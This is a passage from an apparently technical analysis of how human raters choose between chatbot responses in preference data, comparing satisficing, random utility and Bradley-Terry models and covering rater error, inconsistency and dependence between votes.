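The terms cover the cases where only A is acceptable, where both are and the rater reads A first, and where neither is. Moving A to the right changes q to 1 − q in the middle term and leaves the rest alone, so the position effect is

(2q − 1)ab.

The position effect is proportional to the probability that both responses are acceptable. In the running example, A, B, C and D have scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, and a threshold of 60 corresponds to a τ of 6. If raters always start on the left, moving the better response from left to right lowers its win rate by 64 percentage points in the pair A, B, but by only 0.6 points in the pair C, D. So the position effect is still much larger for good pairs than for bad ones when acceptability is noisy.

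Sandorf and colleagues simulated choices by satisficers, varying the threshold and the number of options, to measure how much including the threshold in the model improves the fit. Each simulated dataset had 1,000 choices. When the fallback was utility maximisation, adding the threshold raised the share of correctly predicted choices by at most 1.8 percentage points with two options and 7.6 with 50. With two options, the largest average gain in log-likelihood was about 25. One extra parameter needs a gain of only 1.92 to be significant at the 5% level, so satisficing can be detectable in pairs even though modelling it barely improves prediction. The simulations assume that the analyst knows the order in which people look at the options.

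They then applied the model to wine choices by people in the UK. Some people saw three, six or nine bottles at once. Others started with none and clicked to reveal up to nine, one at a time. Everyone could also decline to buy. The table shows how much the threshold improved the log-likelihood, both on its own and in models that already had a separate constant for each position.

| What people saw | Choices | Gain without position constants | Gain with position constants |
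|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bottles at once | 4,774 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| 6 bottles at once | 4,652 | 56.8 | 1.4 |
| 9 bottles at once | 4,437 | 186.2 | 0.002 |
| Up to 9, revealed one at a time | 3,691 | 2.6 | 27.0 |

When people saw all the bottles at once, they tended to choose ones further to the left. A threshold can explain some of this, but constants for position explain it better, and adding a threshold to those constants explains almost nothing more. An analyst who fitted a threshold without the constants could easily conclude that people were satisficing when they simply preferred the left.

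When people revealed bottles one at a time, the threshold gave a clear improvement. In over a quarter of these choices, people took the bottle they had just revealed and left others hidden. This fits satisficing, but they may also have stopped because revealing another bottle wasn't worth another click.

The people who saw three bottles at once were in the situation most like a rater's, and their choices provide no real evidence for a threshold. This result doesn't rule out satisficing by raters, because the model assumed everyone read from left to right and because a label is much quicker to read than a chatbot's answer. Time pressure might also matter. Sandorf and colleagues describe an eye-tracking experiment by Reutskaja and colleagues in which people chose under a strict time limit, with a fine for exceeding it, and their choices partly fitted satisficing.

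### What existing rater data could show

No published study appears to directly compare satisficing with random utility on reward-model training data. Existing datasets could test some of the predictions, but each has a limitation.

PRISM's participants had to rate every response on the screen from 1 to 100, so they had little opportunity to stop after the first good one. Their ratings do measure quality on an absolute scale, which pairwise votes can't do. If people judged responses on Simon's original two-value scale, their ratings might bunch into a high group and a low group. But satisficing with a threshold on a finer utility scale doesn't predict bunching.

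The choices inferred from a person's PRISM ratings are also transitive by construction. If someone rates X at 80, Y at 60 and Z at 40, then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and X must also beat Z. Pooling many people's ratings of the same responses can still produce a majority cycle, but the pooled choices always fit random utility, because each person's ratings amount to a ranking, possibly with ties. Regularity also holds automatically if the analyst makes a smaller menu by deleting a response after the ratings are in. The absence of violations within PRISM's menus is therefore not evidence that people maximise utility.

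Comparisons between different PRISM menus are more informative, because a response's rating might depend on the other responses shown with it. A rater might give the same answer 85 next to poor answers and 70 next to excellent ones. An analyst could test whether one model's ratings fall when the other models on the menu are stronger. Such a drop would be evidence that raters adapt their standards to the menu, but not that they stop early.

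Arena has separate buttons for a tie and for two bad answers. Someone who stopped at the first good answer would have no basis for calling a tie, so a tie between two good answers suggests that the voter looked at both. If most voters satisficed strictly, ties between strong models should be rare. Some voters may call a tie just to move on, so ties don't prove careful reading.

Arena's button for two bad answers can help show where the threshold lies, but it also removes some of the most useful evidence. In the running example, a satisficer forced to choose between C and D always picks C. With the button, the same person could vote that both are bad, and an analysis of decisive votes would then drop the pair. The remaining votes on bad answers would come disproportionately from people with lower standards. The threshold for calling an answer bad may also be lower than the threshold for stopping,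 since an answer can be too good to call bad but not good enough to stop reading.

An analyst can test the prediction that the position effect grows with the probability that both responses are acceptable, provided the dataset records which side each response was on. For Arena, the analyst could estimate this probability from how often each model receives votes that both answers are bad. Published analyses of human votes don't seem to report how the position effect varies with quality. An average position effect wouldn't be enough to show satisficing, since careless voters and maximisers who habitually click left would also produce one.

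Response times could help to separate these explanations. A 300-word answer takes over a minute to read carefully, so stopping after the first one should save a noticeable amount of time. When a satisficer picks the first answer they read, the time should depend only on the length of that answer. A maximiser should hesitate over two good answers that are close in quality, as people did over nearly equal options in the experiment that Xing reanalysed, while a satisficer should decide quickly. Times are noisy, though, because people skim, take breaks and read at different speeds.

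### A direct test

A purpose-built experiment could avoid most of these problems. Each prompt would have four responses chosen to resemble A, B, C and D. Two would be good and two bad, and the gap in quality between the good ones would be similar to the gap between the bad ones.

1. *Measure acceptability separately.* One group of raters sees a single response at a time, scores it from 0 to 100, and says whether they would have used it without looking at another. These people shouldn't take part in the comparisons, because asking about acceptability could make them adopt a threshold.
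2. *Collect repeated comparisons.* A second group compares every pair and every set of three, and the interface puts the responses in random positions. Many raters judge each menu. Some return after a week and see the same pairs with the sides swapped, which shows whether one person picks the left response both times.
3. *Record what people read.* Half of the second group sees all the responses at once. The other half sees closed boxes and clicks to open each response, so the computer records the order and whether the rater opened them all.

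The table shows what three idealised raters would do. The satisficer has a fixed threshold between the good and bad responses and usually starts on the left.

| Measurement | Maximiser with a left bias | Satisficer | Careless rater who favours the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position effect in a close, good pair | Moderate | Large | Large |
| Position effect in a close, bad pair | Same as in the good pair | None | Large |
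| Opens the second box after a good response | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Opens the second box after a bad response | Yes | Yes | Rarely |

The closed boxes would also identify raters who find both responses acceptable and click the left one by default, because they open both boxes.

Closed boxes may change how people behave. In the arithmetic task, students missed the best option in 34% of rounds in the ordinary version, 40% with a time limit, and 44% when they were also paid for provisional choices. These averages across menu types, reported by Caplin and colleagues, suggest that how search is recorded affects how much people search. Having to click could likewise encourage raters to stop early. If the two halves of the second group choose differently, the reading records can't be assumed to show what people do when both responses are visible.

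The number of votes needed depends on how many raters satisfice. If 20% do, and those raters start on the left 80% of the time, the position effect would be 12 percentage points larger in the good pairs than in the bad ones. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 2,200 votes on these two kinds of pairs, pooled across prompts. If only 10% of raters satisfice, it takes about 8,700. Both figures assume independent votes.

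The analyst would then fit three models to part of the data:

- Bradley-Terry, with a constant for the left position.
- A random utility model with correlated errors and the same constant, using the sets of three to estimate the correlations.
- The satisficing model, with acceptability taken from the first group and an estimated probability of starting on the left.

Bradley-Terry could fit worse than the satisficing model just because it assumes independent errors, so the second model is included. Taking acceptability from the first group also keeps the satisficing model's thresholds from being tuned to fit the votes.

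The analyst should then compare the log-likelihood, under each model, of votes by raters left out of the fitting. In a second comparison, the analyst would fit the models to pairs and test them on choices from sets of three. The overall differences will probably be small. In Sandorf and colleagues' simulations, the largest gain with two options was about 0.025 per choice, even though everyone followed the satisficing model. The analyst should therefore also report the results for close, good pairs separately, because the models disagree most there.

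The regularity and triangle tests are needed to tell whether random utility fails, because the satisficing model could do better even if random utility holds. If adding C to A and B raises A's share, which breaks regularity, one plausible explanation is that raters' threshold rises with the size or quality of the menu. The first group's acceptability judgements can't confirm this, because those raters saw each response alone. One could check it with the closed boxes by telling some raters that there are two responses and others that there are three, then comparing how often they stop after the same first response.

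The experiment should include both trained raters with written guidelines and ordinary chatbot users, because a null result from the trained raters alone would be weak evidence about the users.

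## How do rater errors and differences between raters change the result?

The basic satisficing model predicts many choices with certainty. In the running example, a satisficer with a threshold of 60 never picks C over A. Suppose this rater picks the wrong response by accident 5% of the time and judges A and C 20 times. The chance of at least one reversal is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and a single reversal refutes the model unless it allows for error. Bradley-Terry gives every response some chance of winning, so no single choice can refute it.

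Utility maximisation without noise is just as fragile. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) had 138 people each choose from 50 menus of gift cards and let them pick more than one option. He had to discard an average of 22% of each person's choices to make the rest fit a utility ranking. The choices were still far from random. He never had to discard more than 28 of a person's 50 choices, but he nearly always had to discard at least 30 for simulated people who chose at random.

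The analyst has to include rater error in the model, because collecting more votes doesn't correct for it. In a small sample, C might beat A once by accident but never beat B, which breaks the rule that only always-chosen responses can be in random pairs. In a large sample, each response occasionally beats every other, so all four count as always-chosen and satisficing fits trivially, with even D labelled acceptable.

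### What a slip rate predicts

Suppose response X beats response Y 95% of the time, and Y beats response Z 95% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds are 19 to 1 in each pair, so the odds of X over Z are 19 × 19 = 361 to 1, and X wins 99.7% of the time. The same 95% rates would also appear if all raters ranked the responses X, Y, Z but clicked the wrong one 5% of the time. X would then beat Z only 95% of the time. In 1,000 votes on X and Z, Z would win about 3 under Bradley-Terry and 50 if its only wins came from misclicks.

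A general random utility model can match either figure, because the triangle inequality allows X to beat Z anywhere from 90% to 100% of the time.

A failure of the product rule may therefore mean only that raters slip. An analyst can check by adding a slip rate e to Bradley-Terry:

P(A over B) = e + (1 − 2e) × σ(r(A) − r(B)).

If this fits much better than the ordinary formula, raters may have a single utility scale but sometimes fail to follow it.

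If raters click the wrong response at a constant rate, their slips can't make pairwise choices that fit random utility appear to violate it, apart from sampling error. Clicking the wrong response 5% of the time gives the same choice probabilities as reversing one's ranking 5% of the time, and a mixture of rankings and reversed rankings is still a mixture of rankings. But slips can hide a real violation. If the true probabilities around a cycle of three responses sum to 2.05, a 5% slip rate lowers the sum to 1.995, just under the limit of 2.

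Unequal slip rates can create a violation. If everyone ranks the responses X, Y, Z but slips 2% of the time on X and Y, 2% on Y and Z, and 10% on X and Z, the sum is 0.98 + 0.98 + 0.10 = 2.06, which exceeds the limit of 2. For this to happen, the slip rate on X and Z must be higher than the other two rates combined, which seems unlikely when X and Z are the furthest apart in quality.

### Why a rater might answer differently

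Besides misplaced clicks, slips include the errors Birnbaum (2013) notes in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*: a person may misread the problem, misremember the information, combine it wrongly or forget what they decided.

A rater may also change their answer without making a mistake. Their utility may fluctuate, for example if they want a short answer in the morning and a detailed one in the afternoon. Their threshold may fluctuate too, or they may have no settled preference. Some people seem to vary their answers on purpose. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) cites an experiment in which people randomised their answers when they faced the same choice several times in a row.

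The next table shows how these sources of variation affect a satisficer who is equally likely to start with either response. The threshold is 60, except in the last row, where it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The row for fluctuating utility uses Sandorf and colleagues' formula from the previous section, with the same scores and threshold.

| Source of variation | A over B (both good) | C over D (both bad) | A over D (mixed) |
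|---|---|---|---|
| Search order only | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Slips on 5% of votes | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| No settled preference on 10% of votes | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Fluctuating utility | 58% | 73% | 97% |
| Fluctuating threshold | 65% | 85% | 85% |

Choice percentages alone can't separate slips from absent preferences, because a rater who picks at random on 10% of votes picks the wrong response on 5%, the same share as a rater who slips on 5%. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about random utility models. They accept that a rater who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a genuine but weak preference, but the same model also fits a rater who has no preference and one who is reacting to wording or presentation order.

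In every row, the satisficer still chooses differently in the good and bad pairs. A maximiser who errs 5% of the time would choose the better response 95% of the time in both pairs, and the Bradley-Terry rater would choose it 73% of the time in both. With errors, the satisficer no longer makes any choice with certainty, but comparing A and B with C and D can still help distinguish it from the other two raters.

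### Estimating error from repeated judgements

True-and-error models estimate the slip rate from trials in which the same person makes the same choice twice within a block, with other choices in between. They assume that the person's true preference stays the same within the block, so any reversal comes from error. True preferences may differ between people and, in the individual version of the model, between blocks for the same person. *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) applies the individual version to risky decisions.

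Let p be the probability that the true preference is for Y over X, and e the error rate. Then

- P(Y both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²
- P(X both times) = (1 − p)(1 − e)² + pe²
- P(X then Y) = P(Y then X) = e(1 − e).

In Birnbaum's example, the probability p of truly preferring Y is 0.63 and the error rate e is 0.11, so people choose Y 60% of the time on each occasion. If the two answers were independent, people would choose Y both times in 36% of blocks. The model predicts 50%, because both answers reflect the same true preference. People reverse their choice in 2e(1 − e) of blocks, about 20% here, and an analyst can calculate e from that rate. Estimating a 5% error rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 250 repeated pairs.

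Birnbaum reports that the alternative assumption, that each person has one fixed preference and all inconsistency comes from slips, fails for some people. In experiments with Bahra, a few participants reversed all 20 of their choices from one block to another. If each choice were an independent coin toss, a complete reversal would occur in about one in a million pairs of blocks.

True-and-error models can also detect patterns that overall percentages hide. Birnbaum imagines someone whose choices form a cycle in every block, in one direction in 12 blocks and in the opposite direction in 8. Overall, this person makes each choice in the more common cycle 60% of the time, which satisfies the triangle inequality even though no block fits any ranking. In a similar invented dataset that includes errors, the true-and-error model attributes 98% of blocks to the two cycles.

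The method could reveal satisficing in chatbot raters. Suppose A is on the left in the first showing and on the right in the second, and a satisficer starts on the left 80% of the time. The rater picks A and then B in 64% of blocks, but B and then A in only 4%. The true-and-error model requires these figures to be equal, so it does not fit. For C and D, a satisficer who slips 5% of the time reverses in each direction in 4.75% of blocks, and the model fits. A maximiser with a constant left bias would reverse more often in one direction than the other for both pairs.

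If the search order were random and unrelated to position, the reversals in A and B would be symmetric, and the analyst would estimate an error rate of 50% for the good pair and 5% for the bad one. That difference would be suspicious because the two pairs have the same gap in utility.

Schramm points out that the individual version needs a lot of data for adequate statistical power, which is hard to get in practice. People's choices also change as they repeat a task. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* finds that by the fifth time people face the same menus, the vast majority make at most one "mistaken" choice, but it warns that too many repetitions cause fatigue.

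As a rater tires, their threshold may drift gradually instead of jumping between blocks. In *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)*, Birnbaum and Quan (2020) simulated data from 57 versions of a model whose parameters change at random over time, and found that the true-and-error analysis is robust to certain violations of its assumptions. They were studying risky decisions, but the same model structure could describe a drifting threshold.

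### How consistent are raters?

Few figures exist on how often raters agree with themselves because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, widely used RLHF datasets rarely include two judgments of the same output by the same person. They found two datasets that allow an approximate check. In PRISM, participants scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were.

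Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model's sentence embeddings to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by one person | 683 | 673 |
| Scores less than 15 points apart | 80% | 64% |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56% | 37% |

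In PRISM, 20% of all pairs are inconsistent, but the median rater is inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. Both figures can be right only if most of the pairs came from the more consistent half of raters.

The PluriHarms figures overstate inconsistency, because in four of the seven pairs of prompts, one prompt was more harmful than the other. For the three pairs with equivalent meanings, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

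In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent cases involved the same prompt and response. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 57% of these were non-attitudes, where the content gave the rater no basis for a preference. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Another 32% were preferences the rater constructed on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. These percentages describe only cases already known to be inconsistent. Some raters may also have changed their score because the competing responses differed.

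In PluriHarms, raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than the rest. Removing the highly inconsistent raters raised the mean scores and flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The abstract gives the shift in means as over 13 points, but the results section reports 13.2 as the gap between the two groups. If the groups are equal in size, removing one moves the overall mean by only half the gap, or 6.6 points.

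Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't symmetric noise that averages out. That seems right for these data, but part of the relationship may come from the scale. Someone who scores every prompt near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent raters would favour people who give high scores. Removing raters at random would also flip some close majorities. The 18.6% therefore shows that labels depend on who is in the pool, but it doesn't show that the filtered labels are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

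These are also scores rather than choices between responses. A rater who is generous one day and strict the next may give the same answer scores 30 points apart and still rank every pair the same way.

### Noise or lasting disagreement?

Agreement between raters is easier to measure than self-agreement, since in some datasets, such as HelpSteer2-Preference, several people judge each pair. But a disagreement rate is hard to interpret on its own. If raters split 50-50 on a pair, every rater may be unsure, or half may firmly prefer one response and half the other, or nobody may have a preference and the interface forces them to pick. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous votes aren't enough to tell these cases apart, no matter how many votes are collected.

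Two changes to the task solve the problem under their assumptions. Letting raters abstain reveals how often they have no preference. Having the same rater repeat a comparison separates noise from lasting disagreement, because noise alone would make people disagree with themselves as often as with others. In Birnbaum's example, two different people disagree 48% of the time, while one person disagrees with themselves 20% of the time. The 28-point gap measures lasting differences between people. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data.

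Forced choices may hide a fair amount of indifference. When Gerasimou's participants saw two options, they picked both 16% of the time.

Repeated comparisons could mislead if raters are satisficers who choose the first acceptable response they read. Suppose they find both A and B acceptable. If the interface randomises the positions each time, raters who start on the left will disagree with themselves as often as with others, and the analyst will see pure noise. If the positions stay the same, and some raters habitually start on the left and others on the right, each rater will make the same choice every time. The analyst would then mistake a difference in reading habits for a lasting difference in taste.

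Estimating how much raters' preferences vary doesn't always require repeats of the same pair. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that two judgements by the same person, even about different prompts, are enough, whereas most practical learning methods can't consistently estimate this variation from anonymous votes.

Another option is to show each rater three responses instead of two. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) consider a pool in which half the raters have the opposite preferences to the other half. Every pair splits 50-50, as it would if all the raters were indifferent. They show that if utility is a weighted sum of known features, having each rater choose once among three responses is enough to identify the distribution of preferences, given enough raters and enough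 variety in the responses.

Suppose that three responses are short, medium and long. Their scores are 0, 3 and 6 for half the raters, and 6, 3 and 0 for the rest. Raters choose the medium response only 5% of the time, compared with 33% if they were indifferent. Inferring from this low rate that raters disagree assumes that they maximise utility with Gumbel errors. Satisficers might avoid the medium response because they read it last.

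Even when the analyst wants only the average preference, a pooled Bradley-Terry fit can get its direction wrong. In an example from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), 70% of raters give X a score 1 higher than Y, and 30% give it a score 4 lower. X scores 0.5 lower on average but wins 52% of the pooled votes, so the fit puts it slightly ahead. Raters with strong preferences have too little influence because someone who already chooses Y 98% of the time can hardly choose it more often.

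Aouad and colleagues propose using only which response is more likely to win, not how much more likely. This recovers the direction of the average preference if raters' differences are symmetric around the average. They aren't symmetric in this example, so the method would also favour X.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, use repeats instead. If X wins W of one rater's d judgements, one of their methods estimates the gap in scores as

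H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0.

Four wins out of four give an estimate of 2.08, whereas the usual log-odds would be infinite. In the example above, the average estimate across many raters favours X with up to four judgements per rater, and correctly favours Y with five or more. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed in the worst case grows only logarithmically as the gap in average utility shrinks. But most datasets don't contain even a handful of repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that an early Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

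Response times could replace repeated comparisons. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) assumes that people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences produce fast choices. If everyone has the same threshold, the average preference of an anonymous pool can be estimated from choices and response times together. This model would fail for a satisficer who quickly takes the first acceptable answer, because the speed would be misread as a strong preference.

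### When a pool hides satisficing

Suppose that raters differ only in their thresholds. They all give A, B, C and D the utilities from the running example, and they all read the shorter response first. Suppose also that worse responses are shorter, so the search order is always D, C, B, A.

| Threshold | Share of raters | Acceptable responses | Choices match this ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 40% | A | A, B, C, D |
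| 60 | 30% | A, B | B, A, C, D |
| 35 | 20% | A, B, C | C, B, A, D |
| 20 | 10% | all | D, C, B, A |

Each rater's choices match one ranking, so the pool's choices fit a random utility model. The same is true of any population of satisficers whose thresholds and search orders don't depend on the menu. No test of random utility can therefore detect satisficing in this pool, even with unlimited votes on every menu.

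B beats A 60% of the time, although every rater values A more. An analyst who assumes that raters maximise utility would wrongly conclude that 60% of them prefer B.

Repeating the comparisons wouldn't correct the mistake, because each rater gives the same answer every time. Saravanan and colleagues' method would classify the split as lasting disagreement and, if it exceeded the chosen cut-off, recommend personalisation. The personalised chatbot would then give 60% of raters the response they value less. To discover the problem, the analyst would have to record what people read or change the reading order, for example by adding a version of A that is shorter than B but equally good.

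## How does dependence between judgements change the result?

Most of the calculations so far treat votes as independent. Real votes are often linked, because one rater casts many of them, several concern the same prompt, or a rater remembers an earlier answer. These links can make a test reject a true model too often or hide a real violation.

| Source of dependence | Likely effect on a test |
|---|---|
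| One rater makes many judgements | Standard errors are too small, so the test rejects true models too often |
| Many votes concern a few prompts | The same, if the conclusion is about prompts in general |
| Raters remember earlier answers | Repeats add little information, and raters who try to be consistent hide cycles |
| Tastes or thresholds drift during a session | A single scale may fail, and random utility may seem to fail if everyone sees the pairs in the same order |
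| Pairs come from one ranking or set of ratings | Cycles can't appear, and the evidence that one response is best looks too strong |
| Sampling adapts to earlier votes | Likelihoods stay valid, but average win rates and repeated significance checks can mislead |

### Many votes from one rater

Suppose an analyst measures how often raters choose the longer response. Some raters like long answers more than others do, so a rater's choice on one pair helps to predict their choice on the next. If each rater makes m judgements, and any two judgements by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent votes by a factor called the design effect:

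design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If each rater makes 20 judgements and the correlation between judgements by the same rater is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. This means 1,000 comparisons give about as much information as 513 independent ones. Standard errors grow by a factor of √1.95, or about 1.4, so a z-score of 2.2 falls to 1.6 and the p-value rises from 0.03 to 0.12.

A minority of satisficers is enough to produce a correlation of 0.05. In the experiment proposed earlier, 20% of raters satisfice and start with the left response 80% of the time. They choose the left response in 80% of good pairs, while the other raters choose it in 50%. This difference alone gives one rater's left-right choices on good pairs a correlation of 0.06. If each rater judges ten good pairs and ten bad ones, the experiment needs about 2,700 votes instead of 2,200.

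Dependence can also help if each rater contributes equally to both groups being compared. Suppose some raters habitually click left, equally often in good and bad pairs. The habit cancels when the analyst subtracts one position effect from the other, and the factor becomes 1 − ρ, or 0.95 in the example. Giving every rater both kinds of pair is therefore better than giving good pairs to some raters and bad pairs to others.

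The same formula applies to votes that share a prompt. If 2,000 votes cover only ten prompts, and votes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 40.8 and the votes give about as much information as 49 votes on separate prompts. They still measure choices on those ten prompts precisely enough to test the product rule within each one, but they give much less information about prompts in general. Repeated prompts don't seem to matter much in the Arena votes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* reports multipliers of 1.37, 1.25 and 1.10 after removing duplicates, almost the same as before.

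### Choosing a correction

A cluster bootstrap is usually the safest correction when there are many raters. It draws raters at random with replacement, keeps all the votes of each rater drawn, and refits the model. The standard error is the spread of the estimates over thousands of repetitions. The method needs no assumption about how one rater's votes depend on each other, but it works poorly with only a dozen or so raters.

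The resampled unit also has to be large enough to contain the dependence. For the Arena multipliers, resampling voters or pairs of models gives narrower intervals than resampling whole families of models, presumably because models in a family share traits that affect all of their contests. If judgements are correlated both within raters and within prompts, the analyst can add the variance clustered by rater to the variance clustered by prompt, then subtract the variance clustered by each combination of rater and prompt.

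An overdispersion correction, like dividing by 1.71 for the Arena votes, doesn't require knowing who cast each vote. It is reasonable if dependence inflates the variance of every count by about the same factor. It fails if each rater judges each pair once. The votes on any one pair then come from different people and vary as independent votes would, even if each person's tastes link their votes on different pairs. In that case the divisor is close to 1, so the correction has almost no effect.

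A permutation test is appropriate when the null hypothesis makes some labels interchangeable. Suppose the interface places responses on the left or right at random. If position affects nobody, each rater would have made the same choices with the sides swapped. The analyst can keep the choices, reassign the sides at random thousands of times, and count how often the left response wins at least as many comparisons as it did in the real data. This test is valid however strongly one rater's votes depend on each other, because the interface assigned the sides independently. Shuffling votes between raters would be invalid because it would break up that dependence.

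### Pairs extracted from rankings

Some projects ask raters to rank several responses and then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of A, B, C and D yields six pairs. Six separate choices could turn out in 64 ways, 40 of which contain a cycle, but a ranking can produce only the other 24. A rater who ranks the responses at random therefore never produces a cycle, while a rater who chooses at random in six separate comparisons produces a cycle 62.5% of the time.

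A transitivity test on extracted pairs thus shows nothing about how people choose, even if the analyst pools many complete rankings. Pairs derived from PRISM's ratings have the same problem.

Extracted pairs can still violate the product rule, but the usual tests give the wrong p-values. Suppose raters rank equally good responses in random order. If X beats Y, then X probably ranks high and is more likely to beat Z as well, which gives these two results a correlation of 1/3. But if X beats Y, then Y probably ranks low and is *less* likely to beat Z, which gives a correlation of −1/3. The design-effect formula turns these correlations into two opposite errors:

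- With four ranked responses, X appears in three pairs, so the variance of its number of wins is 1 + 2 × 1/3 = 1.67 times what independent votes would give. With nine responses the factor is 3.33. The evidence that X is better or worse than the rest looks stronger than it is.
- Around the cycle of X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, the factor is 1 − 2 × 1/3, or 1/3. A product-rule test that assumes independence is then far too cautious. With three responses, it rejects a true single scale about 0.07% of the time instead of 5%, and it misses departures that a corrected test would detect.

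Resampling whole rankings avoids both errors.

OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT (2022), an early language model trained with RLHF, describes a related problem in training. Raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. When the developers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response could appear in up to eight different pairs. They instead kept the pairs from one ranking together in the same training step and averaged their losses:

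loss for one ranking = −(1 / number of pairs) × sum of log σ(r(higher) − r(lower)).

Every ranking then has the same weight, whether it contains 6 pairs or 36, and the network scores each response only once per step. This grouping addresses overfitting, but an analyst who counts the pairs as independent votes will still get the wrong p-values.

### Sampling that adapts to earlier votes

Liu and colleagues note that preference data is often collected through active learning, in which the system uses earlier answers to decide what to ask next. Arena also adapts its choice of pairs. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* argues that the likelihood remains valid because the choice depends only on votes already observed. The probability of the whole dataset is the product of the chances of showing each pair, given the earlier votes, and the chances of each vote, given the pair. The models' scores affect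 only the chances of the votes, so the chances of showing each pair cancel when the analyst compares two sets of scores.

The argument fails if the system's choice depends on something that affects votes but is missing from the model. For instance, if a system sends harder prompts to closely matched models, different pairs get different mixes of prompts, which can create false violations of even random utility.

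Simpler methods can go wrong even without such a hidden factor. Suppose X and Y are evenly matched, and the system asks for a second vote only if X wins the first. X's win rate is then 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, which averages 37.5%. Dividing total wins by total votes across many such contests gives the correct 50%. Analysts can cause a similar problem if they test after each fifth of the data and stop at the first significant result, which raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%.

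Adaptive sampling makes satisficing especially hard to detect. Active learning often favours pairs whose winner is uncertain. In the running example, a satisficer always chooses C over D, so the system would soon stop showing that pair. The same rater would split their votes between A and B, so the system would keep showing A and B. The data would then contain many close, good pairs and few close, bad ones, but the test for satisficing needs both.

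### Memory and drift

A rater who recognises a pair may repeat their earlier answer, or deliberately give a different one. Repeating it makes the rater look more reliable than they are, which lowers the error rate an analyst estimates from repeated judgements. A rater who remembers choosing X over Y and Y over Z may also choose X over Z just to be consistent.

Psychologists try to prevent this by putting other questions between repeats. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, describe an experiment in which 18 people each made 800 choices, mostly between gambles. Of these, 200 were distractors, and at least 24 choices separated one showing of a pair from the next. Such spacing may work less well for chatbot responses, which are more distinctive than gambles that differ by a few dollars. A rater who judges every pair from a set of four responses also sees each one three times, and can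 choose it later without reading it again. A record of what raters read would therefore be most informative the first time each response appears.

Language models don't have this problem if each trial starts afresh, as in Song and colleagues' transitivity tests, where no choice could influence another. The closest human equivalent is to show each person only one pair per prompt, but then the analyst can't see whether one person's choices are consistent with each other.

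Drift is harder to avoid. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), imagine a student who offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places three times a week. She always picks the one nearer to where she is teaching:

| Day | Her ranking |
|---|---|
| Monday | alumni centre, library, coffee shop |
| Wednesday | library, coffee shop, alumni centre |
| Friday | coffee shop, alumni centre, library |

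She chooses the alumni centre over the library with probability 2/3, and likewise the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. These three probabilities sum to 2, the largest sum that a random utility model allows.

That calculation assumes the student offers every pair equally often on each day. If he offered each of these pairs only on a day when she prefers the first-named place, the probabilities would sum to 3, as in the earlier example where each pair of models received a different kind of prompt. A rating session has the same flaw if raters' tastes drift and they all see the pairs in the same order.

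Shuffling the order for each rater has the same effect as giving every pair the same mix of prompts. It keeps a test of random utility valid, but not a test of a single scale.

### When frequencies hide the pattern

Mathematical psychologists have disagreed about whether drift can make choice frequencies misleading. Regenwetter and colleagues used the triangle inequality to re-examine Amos Tversky's 1969 evidence for intransitive preferences and data from more than 20 other studies. They concluded that violations were no more common than the roughly 5% expected by chance. Their own data came from the experiment with 18 people, who chose between every pair from each set of five gambles 20 times. Their statistical test assumed that choices were independent and identically distributed, meaning that a person chose each gamble with a fixed probability and no choice affected another.

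*A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples* (Birnbaum, 2012) objected that people change their minds during an experiment, and that relying on frequencies alone can then lead to the wrong conclusion. Birnbaum illustrated this with invented data on five options. The table shows a smaller version with three responses, in which each rater judges every pair once in each of ten blocks.

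| Rater | Behaviour | X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z | Variance of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Draws a new ranking for every choice: X, Y, Z with probability 60%, otherwise Z, Y, X | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | about 0.75 |
| Switching | Uses X, Y, Z for six blocks, then Z, Y, X for four | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2.24 |
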